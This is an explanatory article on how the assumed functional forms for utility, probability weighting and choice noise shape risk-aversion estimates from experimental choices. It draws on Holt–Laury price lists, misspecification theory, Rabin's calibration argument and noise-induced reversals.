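# How the choice of functional form affects preferences estimated from choices

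## What does it mean to estimate a preference from choices?

A preference is a ranking of options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee will take the tea when offered both. Nobody can observe the ranking directly, so economists and psychologists infer it from what people choose. In a typical experiment, a person makes a few dozen choices, such as between 40 dollars for certain and a coin flip for 100 dollars, and the analyst uses them to estimate a few numbers. These may measure how strongly the person avoids risk, how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size, or how quickly a reward loses value as it is delayed. Economists use the numbers to predict other behaviour, such as who will buy insurance, and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off.

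To get such numbers from the answers, the analyst has to assume a formula for how people value options and another for how they make mistakes, each with a few free parameters, and then find the parameter values that fit the answers best. Each assumed formula is called a functional form. Two analysts who have the same answers but assume different forms can report different preferences for the same person.

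Economists call this procedure structural estimation. In *Behavioral Econometrics for Psychologists*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2007) urged psychologists to use it more widely and described its core as a likelihood function tailored to the theory of choice being studied.

### The value of a gamble

The raw material is a set of questions, which the experimenter picks. Each offers two gambles, and a gamble is a list of outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … (a sure amount is a gamble with one outcome). A utility function u gives each outcome a number. The oldest theory still in wide use, expected utility, values a gamble by the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

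EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences fit this formula. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) restates their result that a person's preferences fit the formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Roughly, the axioms require that the person can compare any two gambles, ranks them without cycles, does not switch abruptly when probabilities change a little, and ignores whatever two gambles have in common when comparing them.

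In this theory, a person's attitude to risk depends only on the curvature of u. A common choice for u is a power of the amount, u(x) = xʳ, which belongs to the CRRA family. The next section compares this family with its main alternative, CARA. If r is below 1, the curve flattens as amounts grow and the person is risk averse. This means that the certainty equivalent of a gamble, the sure amount the person values exactly as much as the gamble, is less than the gamble's average payout. If r equals 1, the person is risk neutral, and if r is above 1, the person is risk seeking.

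Many people, though, pay more than the average payout for a long shot and also pay to remove a small risk, which a single power curve cannot accommodate. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, adds a function w that turns stated probabilities into decision weights. With the outcomes in order from best to worst,

RDU = π₁u(x₁) + … + πₙu(xₙ), where πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

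For a gamble that pays either one prize or nothing, the weight on the prize is w(p). If w(p) = p for every p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in its 1992 version, keeps this kind of weighting and adds a reference point, often the person's current wealth, from which people count gains and losses. For a gamble that pays a gain G with probability p and otherwise costs L,

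PT = w⁺(p)v(G) − λw⁻(1 − p)v(L)

Here v gives the utility of an amount gained or lost, w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ (lambda) is the loss-aversion coefficient. A λ of 2 means a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain.

None of these utility functions has natural units. Add a constant to every utility in the expected-utility formula, or multiply all of them by the same positive number, and every gamble keeps its place in the ranking, much as a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the hotter day hotter. Expected-utility functions are therefore unique only up to scale and origin, and a statement such as "100 dollars gives this person 7 units of utility" has no content. Analysts remove the ambiguity by convention. Chen and Liu set the utility of nothing to 0 and that of the largest outcome to 1, and the examples below do the same. (Prospect theory leaves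 less freedom, because the reference point already has a value of zero.)

### From values to probabilities of choice

A formula for value implies that the person always picks the better option. Real people do not: Chen and Liu cite measurements in which people facing the same risky choice again answer consistently only about 75–85% of the time. An analyst who ruled out mistakes would have to reject almost every theory at the first slip, so the model needs a noise rule. The commonest adds a random error to the value V of each option. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, the result is the logit rule:

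P(A over B) = exp[μV(A)] / (exp[μV(A)] + exp[μV(B)])

Only the difference between the two values affects the choice, so the origin of the utility function is arbitrary. The parameter μ (mu) sets how sharply choice responds to that difference. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire shows that choice approaches random as μ goes to zero, and that the probability of choosing the better option approaches one as μ grows without limit. Bierlaire also shows that choices identify only the product of μ and the utility coefficients. Doubling all utilities and halving μ changes no choice probability, which is another reason to fix the scale by convention.

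The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability that the model, with those values, assigns to the answers the person gave. It is usually the product of the probabilities of the separate answers. Maximum likelihood estimation means searching for the parameter values that make the likelihood largest.

Suppose a person chooses 40 dollars over a coin flip for 100 dollars, but chooses the coin flip when the sure amount drops to 30 dollars. Suppose also that the analyst assumes expected utility with u(x) = (x/100)ʳ and holds μ at 10.

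| Trial value of r | Probability of taking the 40 | Probability of taking the coin flip over 30 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk neutral) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The maximum is at about r = 0.67. At that value, the coin flip has a certainty equivalent of about $35.50, which is between the sure amount the person accepted and the one they turned down. This value of r is the estimate of "risk aversion". It depends on the person's two answers, but also on the questions, the power curve, the assumption of no probability weighting, and the logit rule.

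### Three ways to get the wrong number

Two answers are too few, because a slip on either one would have produced a very different estimate. This is sampling error, and collecting more answers reduces it. The standard error, the usual measure of how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next, is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers.

Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, explains identification by asking what an analyst would know with unlimited data. If two values of a parameter imply the same distribution of data, the parameter is not identified, and no amount of data can tell the two values apart, so the question of identification comes before estimation. Suppose the experimenter asks only the first question above, a million times, and finds that the person takes the 40 dollars in 60% of cases. An exponent of 0.67 with μ at 10 implies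 that frequency, but so does an exponent of 0.5 with μ at about 3.1, which describes a more risk-averse person whose choices are much noisier.

Asking a different question helps distinguish the two descriptions. With 30 dollars as the sure amount, the first implies that the person takes the coin flip 63% of the time, and the second implies 46%. These predictions differ only because the analyst has assumed that the same power curve applies to both amounts and the same μ to both choices. Lewbel calls this identification by functional form and advises against relying on it alone, because an estimate deserves more trust when other sources of identification lead to a similar one.

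A model is misspecified when the process that produced the answers lies outside the family of formulas. This can happen even when the analyst has plenty of answers and each parameter value implies different data. Misspecification is probably normal in applied work. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, reviewed 36 papers from the *American Economic Review* that fitted models by matching summary statistics of the data. Eight of them reported models that did not match those statistics, even though the models had as many free parameters as statistics to match.

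Andrews and colleagues also distinguish two senses of misspecification. A model is statistically misspecified if no parameter value reproduces the distribution of the data, which an analyst can in principle detect. It is econometrically misspecified if it gets the link between the data and the quantity of interest wrong, which can happen even when the model fits the data perfectly.

### What a wrong model estimates

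An estimate from a misspecified model does not wander about as data accumulate. Halbert White showed in "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models", published in *Econometrica* (1982), that under general conditions it converges to a definite limit, now known as the pseudo-true value. The argument is short, and Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, sets it out. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f(θ) the model's distribution when its parameters equal θ. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value under g, which splits in two:

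E[log f(θ)] = E[log g] − D(g‖f(θ))

The first term on the right does not involve θ. The second, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio of the true probability to the model's, taken over data drawn from the true distribution. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Maximizing the likelihood therefore amounts, in the limit, to minimizing the divergence. If the true distribution belongs to the model family, the smallest divergence is zero and the estimate converges to the true parameter. Otherwise, the estimate converges to the parameter that gives the smallest divergence within the family.

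More data therefore makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error that comes from using the wrong model. The usual standard errors are also wrong, because their formula assumes the model is correct. The "sandwich" formula in the same notes corrects them, but it gives a valid confidence interval for the pseudo-true value, which may be far from anything the analyst wanted to know.

For choice data the divergence has a revealing form. Let s(q) be the share of question q in the experiment, P(q) the true probability that the person takes the gamble, and M(q, θ) the model's probability. Then

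D = sum over q of s(q) × { P(q) log[P(q)/M(q, θ)] + (1 − P(q)) log[(1 − P(q))/(1 − M(q, θ))] }

The estimation criterion weights each question by its share of the data. When the model is wrong, fitting some questions better means fitting others worse, so the estimated preference depends on which questions the experimenter asks and how often.

A small constructed case makes the size of the effect visible. Imagine a person whose utility for money is a straight line but who weights probabilities, treating a 10% chance as 0.2 and a 90% chance as 0.7. This is rank-dependent utility with r = 1. The experimenter has two questions: 20 dollars for certain or a 10% chance of 100, and 70 dollars for certain or a 90% chance of 100. The person is exactly indifferent in both, and so takes the gamble half the time. The analyst knows that the noise is logit with μ equal to 10, but assumes expected utility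 with the power curve. These are the values of r to which the estimate converges, for different mixes of the two questions:

| Share of 10% questions | Share of 90% questions | Pseudo-true r |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.43 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.68 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.30 |

The same person can appear clearly risk seeking, nearly risk neutral or strongly risk averse, depending on the mix of questions. With 10,000 answers to the even mix, the standard error would be below 0.01, so the analyst would report with great confidence that the person is nearly risk neutral. Yet the fitted model implies that the person takes the long shot 23% of the time and the near-certain prize 87% of the time, when the person actually takes each 50% of the time.

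The exponent in the expected-utility formula represents the person's entire attitude to risk, while the exponent in the rank-dependent formula represents only part of it. Because the two measure different things, 0.95 isn't nearly right just because the person's utility curve is straight. Andrews and colleagues argue more generally that it makes little sense to speak of a "true" value for a preference parameter outside the functional form it is tied to. What the person would choose and how well off a policy would leave them are still well defined.

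*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) calls a quantity estimated by regression well specified if its target does not depend on how the explanatory variables are distributed. In a choice experiment, those variables are the features of the questions. The definition suggests a way to check a model without a rival theory, by giving some questions more weight than others, fitting the model again, and seeing whether the estimate changes. An earlier companion paper, *Models as Approximations I* (2014), notes that two studies using the same model may reach different values only because their explanatory variables cover different ranges, and that a wrong model looks better over a narrow range.

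The top row of the table is an extreme case of that last point. An experimenter who asked only the 10% question would find that r = 1.43 reproduces the answers perfectly, and reweighting could not reveal a problem because there would be only one question. The fitted model would predict that this person takes the 90% gamble over 70 dollars about 95 times in 100.

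## How does the assumed utility curve change measured risk aversion?

Suppose a person is indifferent between a sure 16 euros and a coin flip for 40 euros or nothing. The coin flip pays 20 euros on average, so this person is willing to give up 4 euros to avoid the risk. At least three quite different utility formulas fit this choice exactly, but they give different predictions when the prizes change.

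### The power curve, the exponential curve and a hybrid

Economists measure how sharply a utility curve bends with two indices from Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Absolute risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), is the fraction by which the value of one more euro falls when the amount x grows by one euro. Relative risk aversion, −x·u″(x)/u′(x), is the percentage by which that value falls when x grows by 1%.

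Constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, holds the relative index at a fixed number ρ (rho):

u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), or log x when ρ = 1

This is the power curve of the previous section with its exponent r written as 1 − ρ. A person with ρ = 0 is risk neutral, and a larger ρ means more risk aversion. Constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, holds the absolute index at a fixed number a:

u(x) = −exp(−ax)

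Under CRRA, multiplying every prize by 100 multiplies the certainty equivalent by 100. Under CARA, adding 100 euros to every prize adds 100 euros to the certainty equivalent.

In the example, CRRA requires 16^(1−ρ) = ½ × 40^(1−ρ), which gives ρ of about 0.24. CARA requires 1 − exp(−16a) = ½ × [1 − exp(−40a)], which gives a of about 0.0206 per euro. A third analyst might assume that utility is a straight line and that the person gives a probability of one half a weight of 0.4. That fits as well, because 0.4 × 40 = 16. These are the certainty equivalents that the three fitted models predict for other coin flips:

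| Coin flip between | CRRA, ρ = 0.24 | CARA, a = 0.0206 | Straight line, weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 and nothing | €16 | €16 | €16 |
| €4,000 and nothing | €1,600 | €34 | €1,600 |
| €140 and €100 | €119.60 | €116 | €116 |

The CARA figure of 34 euros is a ceiling. The certainty equivalent of a coin flip between a prize and nothing cannot exceed (log 2)/a, however large the prize, so the model predicts that this person would rather have 34 euros than an even chance of a billion. CRRA makes no such prediction, but it implies that the person would hardly mind a 40-euro spread if 100 euros were guaranteed. The straight line with a weight matches CRRA in the second row and CARA in the third, so the analyst needs both extra questions to tell the three models apart.

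A hybrid called expo-power utility, which Atanu Saha proposed in 1993, contains both curves:

u(x) = [1 − exp(−a·x^(1−ρ))] / a

The expo-power utility function, U(x) = [1 − exp(−ax^(1−ρ))]/a, has relative risk aversion ρ + a(1−ρ)x^(1−ρ). If ρ is zero, the function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), and as a approaches zero, it approaches constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). When a is positive and ρ is between zero and one, relative risk aversion rises with the amount x while absolute risk aversion falls.

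### What happens when the stakes rise

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) contains the best-known test of these curves and introduced experimental economics' standard instrument for measuring risk aversion, a price list with ten rows. In each row, the subject chooses between a safe gamble, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both gambles and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Most people start with the safe gamble and switch once to the risky one. A risk-neutral person makes four safe choices before switching, and more than four suggests risk aversion.

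If the analyst assumes CRRA, each number of safe choices corresponds to a range of ρ. Holt and Laury ran the list at low stakes and again, for real money, with every prize 20 times as large:

| Safe choices | Implied ρ | Share of subjects, low stakes | Share of subjects, 20 times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | below −0.15 | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 19% |
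| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 22% |
| 8–10 | above 0.97 | 4% | 17% |

Under CRRA the two right-hand columns should match, because multiplying every payoff by the same factor doesn't change how a power function ranks the options. But the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0, and small groups who faced 50 and 90 times the stakes averaged 6.8 and 7.2. CARA predicts too large an increase, and its error is bigger than CRRA's. With a = 0.2, it predicts five safe choices at low stakes, which is about right, but nine at 20 times the stakes.

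Holt and Laury therefore fitted the expo-power curve, together with a noise rule, to all the real-money choices. They estimated ρ = 0.269 and a = 0.029. Under the formula above, those values imply relative risk aversion of about 0.30 at $2, 0.58 at $40 and 1.21 at $180. An analyst who assumed CRRA, which treats relative risk aversion as constant, would have reported a different value at each level of stakes.

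In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, subjects had almost always completed the low-stakes list first. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues objected in a comment on the paper that this order might account for some of the change in risk aversion. Holt and Laury responded in 2005 with new data free of order effects, and risk aversion still increased with real stakes.

Changes in the utility curve may not explain why relative risk aversion rises with the stakes. In *Rationality on the rise*, Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010) obtained certainty equivalents for 56 gambles from 153 people in Beijing, with top prizes above the average subject's monthly income. They estimated both the curvature of utility and probability weighting. For gains, relative risk aversion increased with the stakes, as in the American data, but the estimated curvature barely changed. Instead, people gave lower weights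 to the chance of winning when the prize was large. If that is right, the expo-power curve describes the pattern in Holt and Laury's data well, but the cause is probability weighting, and using an even more flexible utility curve would not correct the error.

Filippin and Crosetto (2016) pooled 54 replications of the Holt–Laury list, with about 7,000 subjects, and their structural estimates supported the simpler curve, CRRA. Holt and Laury found that CRRA could fit very well at any one level of stakes, so this support may reflect a narrow range of prizes. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues had people repeatedly divide money between a safe and a risky asset (*Risk Aversion in a Dynamic Asset Allocation Experiment*). They classified more than half as having falling absolute and rising relative risk aversion, a combination that neither CRRA nor CARA allows.

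### Four prizes, two free numbers

In *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, Goeree and García-Pola (2023) question whether the price list measures the curvature of the utility function at all.

Their version of the list has prizes of $16 and $21 for the safe gamble and $1 and $38.50 for the risky one. All ten rows use the same four prizes, so the only utilities that matter are those of four amounts. Two of them are a matter of convention: set u(1) = 0 and u(38.5) = 1. That leaves two free numbers, u₁ = u(16) and u₂ = u(21). When the chance of the higher prize is p, the person prefers the safe gamble if

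p/(1−p) < u₁/(1−u₂)

The row in which someone switches therefore gives only a range for the ratio on the right. Many pairs of u₁ and u₂ have the same ratio, and these pairs can come from curves with very different shapes.

A person with u₁ = 0.60 and u₂ = 0.65 values $16 and $21 almost equally. The ratio is 1.71, so this person makes six safe choices, and an analyst who assumes CRRA reports ρ between 0.37 and 0.64. But the person's utility curve isn't concave, because it gets steeper again above $21. Utility rises by 0.04 per dollar up to $16, by 0.01 per dollar from $16 to $21, and by 0.02 per dollar after that. The same person would give up a sure $21 for a gamble with the same average, a 7/9 chance of $16 and a 2/9 chance of $38.50.

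Goeree and García-Pola describe estimating risk aversion with an assumed utility curve as a projection. On a graph of u₁ against u₂, each number of safe choices is consistent with a triangle of possible utility values, but CRRA allows only the values on a line that crosses the triangle. An analyst who assumes CRRA therefore assigns everyone in the triangle to that line. Assuming CARA or expo-power would give a different line through the same triangles.

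Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1970 that a risk-averse person prefers any gamble to a mean-preserving spread of it, which is a gamble with the same average and more widely scattered prizes. The test for concavity without a line uses this result. It starts from a gamble A over the four prizes. Gamble B moves a quarter of A's chance of $16 down to $1 and the other three quarters up to $21. Gamble C moves 7/9 of A's chance of $21 down to $16 and the other 2/9 up to $38.50. Both changes leave the average the same. The subject chooses between A and B, then between A and C.

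Under expected utility, a person who prefers A to B must have u₁ ≥ ¾u₂, and a person who prefers A to C must have u₂ ≥ (7/9)u₁ + 2/9. Both inequalities hold exactly when the curve is concave over these four prizes. Neither depends on the probabilities in A, so an expected-utility maximizer should give the same pair of answers however the experimenter sets those probabilities. The design therefore also tests expected utility.

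The 72 subjects, who took part online, completed the price list and then six cases of the new test, each with different probabilities in A. Their pooled answers were:

| Choices | Shape of curve under expected utility | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, A over C | concave (risk averse) | 29.6% |
| A over B, C over A | flattest in the middle | 36.3% |
| B over A, A over C | steepest in the middle | 19.2% |
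| B over A, C over A | convex (risk seeking) | 14.8% |

On the price list, 69.4% of the same people made five or more safe choices, a common result that is usually taken as evidence that most people are risk averse. This group chose the concave pattern 29.7% of the time, no more often than everyone else, and Goeree and García-Pola found no relation between the number of safe choices and concavity (p = 0.64). Only two of the 72 people gave the same pair of answers in all six cases, and only one of those two was risk averse. Goeree and García-Pola conclude that the price list is unfit to measure risk aversion and that its high figure comes from the CRRA assumption.

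### How far to believe the 30%

Four prizes are too few to determine the shape of a utility curve. This follows from geometry and needs no data. The empirical claim that few people are risk averse is less well supported.

The small sample is only a limited problem for the 29.6% figure. Even if each subject's six answers carried no more information than one, the 95% interval would run from about 19% to 40%, well short of a majority. Noise is a bigger problem, because someone counts as risk averse in a given case only after choosing A twice, and random choice alone would produce that a quarter of the time. The gambles are also very close in value. For a person with ρ = 0.5, near the usual price-list estimate, choosing C instead of A lowers the certainty equivalent by 5 to 56 cents, on gambles worth roughly $6 to $29. Choosing B instead of A lowers it by 24 cents to $1.71. The subjects chose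 A over B 66% of the time and A over C 49% of the time. Moderately risk-averse people might choose at close to these rates if they often made mistakes when little was at stake.

Noise would also hide a link between the tasks. Perez, Hollard and Vranceanu (2021), in *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in Risk-Aversion Tasks?*, compared repeated answers in 16 datasets and found that measurement error made up about half the variance in measured risk attitudes for each of four tasks. If that holds for both tasks here, the measured correlation would be about half the true one, and with 72 people a true correlation of 0.4 could easily go undetected.

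Noise doesn't explain everything, though. Sixteen subjects gave the same pair of answers in at least five of the six cases. Their answers look least random, and they chose the concave pattern only 25% of the time, but sixteen is very few people.

Another problem with using the table to count how many people have each type of utility curve is that its middle column holds only if people maximize expected utility, and the same experiment rejects expected utility. In three of the six cases, C offers a 2–14% chance of $38.50 that A lacks. In the other three, B carries a 4–16% chance of $1 that A lacks. A person with an ordinary concave curve who gives small probabilities too much weight would tend to favor C in the first three cases and avoid B in the others. Both tendencies favor the most common pattern in the table, A over B and C over A, even if the curve has no flat stretch in the middle.

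In January 2025, Garcia Pola and Goeree (2025) registered a larger experiment, also titled *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, with 350–400 subjects at a laboratory in Spain. It includes repeated questions, lets subjects say they are indifferent, and offers some choices in which one gamble is plainly better. In the plan filed with the registration, they describe the 72-subject experiment as a pilot and include a second analysis without the noisiest subjects, which is the check the pilot most needs.

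Other recent work still finds that people are risk averse on average. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, base their measures on a person's certainty equivalents for a series of gambles, so the answers can determine the shape of the curve (a later section covers these methods). Healthcare Economist (2025) reports that this approach gives an average risk-aversion coefficient of 0.46 on a standardized scale, with a median of 0.35. On balance, the 30% figure is better evidence that the price list is a poor measure of curvature than that risk aversion doesn't exist.

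### Curvature or probability weighting?

Even an analyst who was sure that the utility curve was smooth could misread the price list, because its rows differ only in their probabilities. Under rank-dependent utility, a person takes the safe gamble in Holt and Laury's original list if

w(p)/(1−w(p)) < [u(1.60) − u(0.10)] / [u(3.85) − u(2.00)]

The right-hand side is the same number in every row while the left-hand side takes a new value in each, so the list contains much more information about the weighting function w than about the curve u.

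An analyst who ignores the weights will mistake them for curvature, as in the previous section's constructed case. Suppose the person who valued the 40-euro coin flip at 16 euros really has straight-line utility and the weight of 0.4. The right-hand side is then 1.50/1.85, or 0.81. In the fifth row, where p is one half, the left-hand side is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so the person takes the safe gamble. The person therefore makes at least five safe choices, which imply a positive ρ under expected utility with CRRA.

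One remedy is to keep every probability at one half and vary the prizes from row to row. In an experiment at the University of Ioannina in Greece, 100 students completed both this kind of list and the Holt–Laury list. When the analysts estimated curvature and weighting together from the Holt–Laury list, ρ was 0.004, indistinguishable from zero, while the weighting function was clearly nonlinear, so all the apparent risk aversion came from the weights. With the varying-prize list, ρ was small and indistinguishable from zero at low stakes, but a significant 0.233 when every prize was five times as large. Combining the curvature from one list with the weights from the other gave better probability forecasts for held-out choices at the higher stakes than either list alone, but did not raise the share of choices predicted correctly.

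These estimates also depend on the formulas assumed for w and u, and the students' answers to the low-stakes list with varying prizes were erratic. Still, the estimates make it hard to equate the number of safe choices with the curvature of utility.

### Levels, labels and rankings

The assumed utility curve can change whether a person is classified as risk averse. In 1981, Musser, Wetzstein and colleagues asked 13 graduate students in an agricultural finance class for certainty equivalents of risky incomes between $0 and $3,500 per academic quarter. They fitted three curves to each student's answers and reported results for 12 students in *Classification of Risk Preferences with Elicited Utility Data*. With a logarithmic curve, all 12 were classified as risk averse. With a quadratic curve, three were risk averse and nine were risk neutral. With a power curve that had a free intercept, all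 12 were risk neutral.

The result is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because the logarithmic curve can only describe people who are risk averse. It also assigns everyone the same absolute risk aversion at a given income, so its 12 labels did not depend on the students' answers. With 15 answers per student, "risk neutral" often meant only that the estimates were too imprecise to rule out neutrality. Still, an agricultural economist who had used just one of the curves would not have known that another could give different labels.

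The students' order survived better than their labels. The quadratic and the power curve picked out the same person as most risk averse and the same person as least, and the two rankings were positively related, though only at the 90% confidence level. There is a simple reason to expect this on a price list: for CRRA or CARA alike, a later switch means a higher coefficient, so changing between them cannot reorder people. Someone who wants to know whether older people are more cautious than younger ones can therefore worry less about the curve than someone who wants to predict how much insurance either group will buy. (The ranking may still reflect probability weighting or noise rather than curvature.)

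The choice of curve can also change whether people appear to depart from expected utility, even when it largely preserves their ranking by risk aversion. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (2007), Choi, Fisman and colleagues had 93 people divide tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay, in 50 rounds with different prices. Their model has a curvature parameter and a kink parameter, which is the extra weight a person places on the worse outcome. A kink of 1 means expected utility, and anything higher means aversion to loss or disappointment. They fitted the model once with CRRA and once with CARA. After they put the two curvature estimates on a common scale, people who were more risk averse under one curve were generally more risk averse under the other. However, the median kink was 1.115 with CRRA and 1.000 with CARA, so the typical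 subject appeared to depart from expected utility only under CRRA.

### Utility of what?

All these calculations apply the curve to the prize alone, whereas the textbook theory applies it to a person's total wealth, including the prize. Under CRRA, the difference is large. Choi and colleagues point out that experimenters rarely observe wealth and by convention set it to zero. In the 16-euro example, that convention gives ρ = 0.24. If the same person starts with 1,000 euros and counts them, the same answer implies ρ of about 21, and with 10,000 euros, about 206. CARA avoids this problem because starting wealth drops out of its comparisons, but it has the 34-euro ceiling.

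Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that, under any concave utility curve, someone who turns down a small favourable bet at every level of wealth must also turn down extremely favourable large ones. If a person always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, the last $100 they own must be worth at least as much to them as the next $110. Because the curve flattens, a dollar at the top of that range is worth at most 100/110 of a dollar at the bottom. Marginal utility therefore falls by at least 9% for every $210 of wealth. After 100 such steps, when the person is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a 13,000th of what it was. At that rate, hardly any prize can make up for a sizeable loss. In one calibration, a person with $290,000 who turns down the small bet at every wealth level up to $300,000 will also turn down an even chance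 of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million.

The argument assumes only that the utility curve is concave, so choosing a different concave curve doesn't avoid the problem. Cox and Sadiraj (2006) replied that the problem comes from applying utility to final wealth. If the curve applies to income from the gamble instead, refusing a small bet at every level of wealth has no such consequence. They add that where the calibration argument does apply, it applies to any theory with a concave function of money gains, including theories of loss aversion. Their reply preserves the laboratory calculations but departs from the textbook version of expected utility, because a person who values changes in income regardless of their final wealth has a reference point, as in prospect theory.

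Rabin's premise that the same person would refuse small bets over a wide range of wealth can also be tested. Experiments that show risk aversion at small stakes usually observe each person at only one level of wealth. *Small stakes risk aversion in the laboratory* describes a design that varied the wealth subjects held within the experiment, and the results strongly contradicted the premise. A laboratory can change someone's wealth only modestly, so this is weak evidence about what the same people would do with an extra $200,000.

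## Can the wrong model of noise pass for a risk attitude?

An estimate of risk aversion depends on how the analyst models errors as well as on the utility function, so the wrong model of errors can make noise look like a preference. In Holt and Laury's list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, a risk-neutral person makes four safe choices, while someone who answers at random makes five on average. A risk-neutral person who answers at random on 30% of the rows will therefore average 4.3 safe choices, and an analyst who ignores the lapses will report slight risk aversion. With the same lapse rate, someone who would otherwise make seven safe choices will average 6.4 and appear less risk-averse than they are.

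Most analysts allow for mistakes, usually with a rule based on utility differences, such as the logit. This creates a problem because the size of those differences depends on the formula for utility.

### Anne and Bob

Economists call such rules Fechnerian, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner. For a safer option S and a riskier option R, the rule is

P(S over R) = F([U(S) − U(R)] / σ)

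Here F is a rising S-shaped curve and σ (sigma) sets the amount of noise. A logistic curve gives the logit rule, and a normal curve gives the similar probit rule.

Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, show what can go wrong with two imaginary people. Anne and Bob both have CRRA utility and normally distributed noise. Anne has a ρ of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, while Bob has a ρ of 0.3 and a noise variance of 1. Since Anne is more risk averse and also makes fewer errors, one would expect her to choose the safe option more often. In one of their examples, each chooses between a sure $14 and a coin flip for $6 or $22, and then between the same options with every prize tripled:

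| | Anne | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gap between the sure $14 and the coin flip | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Gap divided by σ | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Probability of taking the sure $14 | 64% | 63% |
| Factor by which tripling the prizes multiplies the gap | 1.25 | 2.16 |
| New gap divided by σ | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Probability of taking the sure $42 | 68% | 77% |

Under CRRA, tripling every prize multiplies the utility gap by 3^(1−ρ). The noise stays the same, so Bob's choices become much more consistent and Anne's only slightly more so. Once the prizes are about 16% larger, Bob chooses the safer option more often than Anne, even though she is more risk-averse. Sung and Wincelberg call this a reversal.

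An analyst who saw only the tripled choices would find Bob taking the safe option more often, but fitting the model would still give Bob the lower ρ. The model also makes the odd prediction that anyone whose ρ is above 1 will make more mistakes over thousands of dollars than over a few, because that person's utility gap shrinks as the prizes grow.

### Would different noise help?

Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, had already found the problem in models that give everyone the same σ. The standard theory of risk aversion establishes which option a more risk-averse person prefers, but it cannot establish that the utility gap between the options is larger, because utility has no natural units.

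With equal noise, the problem can even make risk aversion impossible to estimate. *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2014) considers a choice between a sure 2 and a gamble that pays 21 with probability 10% and 1 otherwise. It assumes CARA utility and logit noise with μ equal to 2. As the risk-aversion coefficient rises from zero, the probability of taking the gamble falls until the coefficient reaches about 0.32. The probability then rises back towards one half, because the utility curve becomes so flat that the two options have almost the same utility. The model therefore cannot describe anyone who takes this gamble less than about a third of the time. Two coefficients, roughly 0.13 and 0.97, fit a person who takes it 40% of the time. The first implies that the gamble is worth about 1.75 to this person, and the second about 1.11.

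Sung and Wincelberg prove that, for CRRA and CARA, letting the amount of noise vary between people or between pairs of options cannot remove every reversal. Their theorem covers any rule of the form above in which F is smooth, rising and treats the two options symmetrically. F and σ may differ between people, and σ may also differ between pairs, as long as similar pairs have similar σ. If A is more risk averse than B, reversals occur under every noise specification in this class if and only if the ratio u_B″(x)/u_A″(x) has no upper bound.

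The second derivative matters because it measures how much a small risk lowers expected utility. For an even chance of winning or losing a small amount d around x, expected utility falls by about −½u″(x)d². The ratio therefore compares how much the same small risk lowers expected utility for B and for A, each in their own units of utility. Suppose the ratio grows without limit. For any given difference in noise, there is then some x at which B's utility gap exceeds A's by more than that difference can offset. The proof then makes both gaps tiny by comparing S with a gamble that yields R with a small probability and S otherwise. This leaves the ratio of the gaps unchanged, and the shape of F no longer matters because F is almost a straight line near zero.

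For CRRA, the ratio is (ρ_B/ρ_A)·x^(ρ_A−ρ_B). For Anne and Bob, this is 0.375√x, which has no upper bound. The theorem still applies if certainty equivalents replace expected utility, because this is equivalent to using a different σ for each pair.

The theorem is less of a problem for an experiment with a limited range of prizes. For prizes up to $66, the largest in the tripled example, Anne and Bob's ratio never exceeds about 3.05. If Anne's σ were less than a third of Bob's, rather than 71% of it as in the example, she would choose the safer option at least as often as Bob in every such pair. So the result is mainly a warning against applying estimates from one range of stakes to another, a concern that follows from Rabin's argument even without noise.

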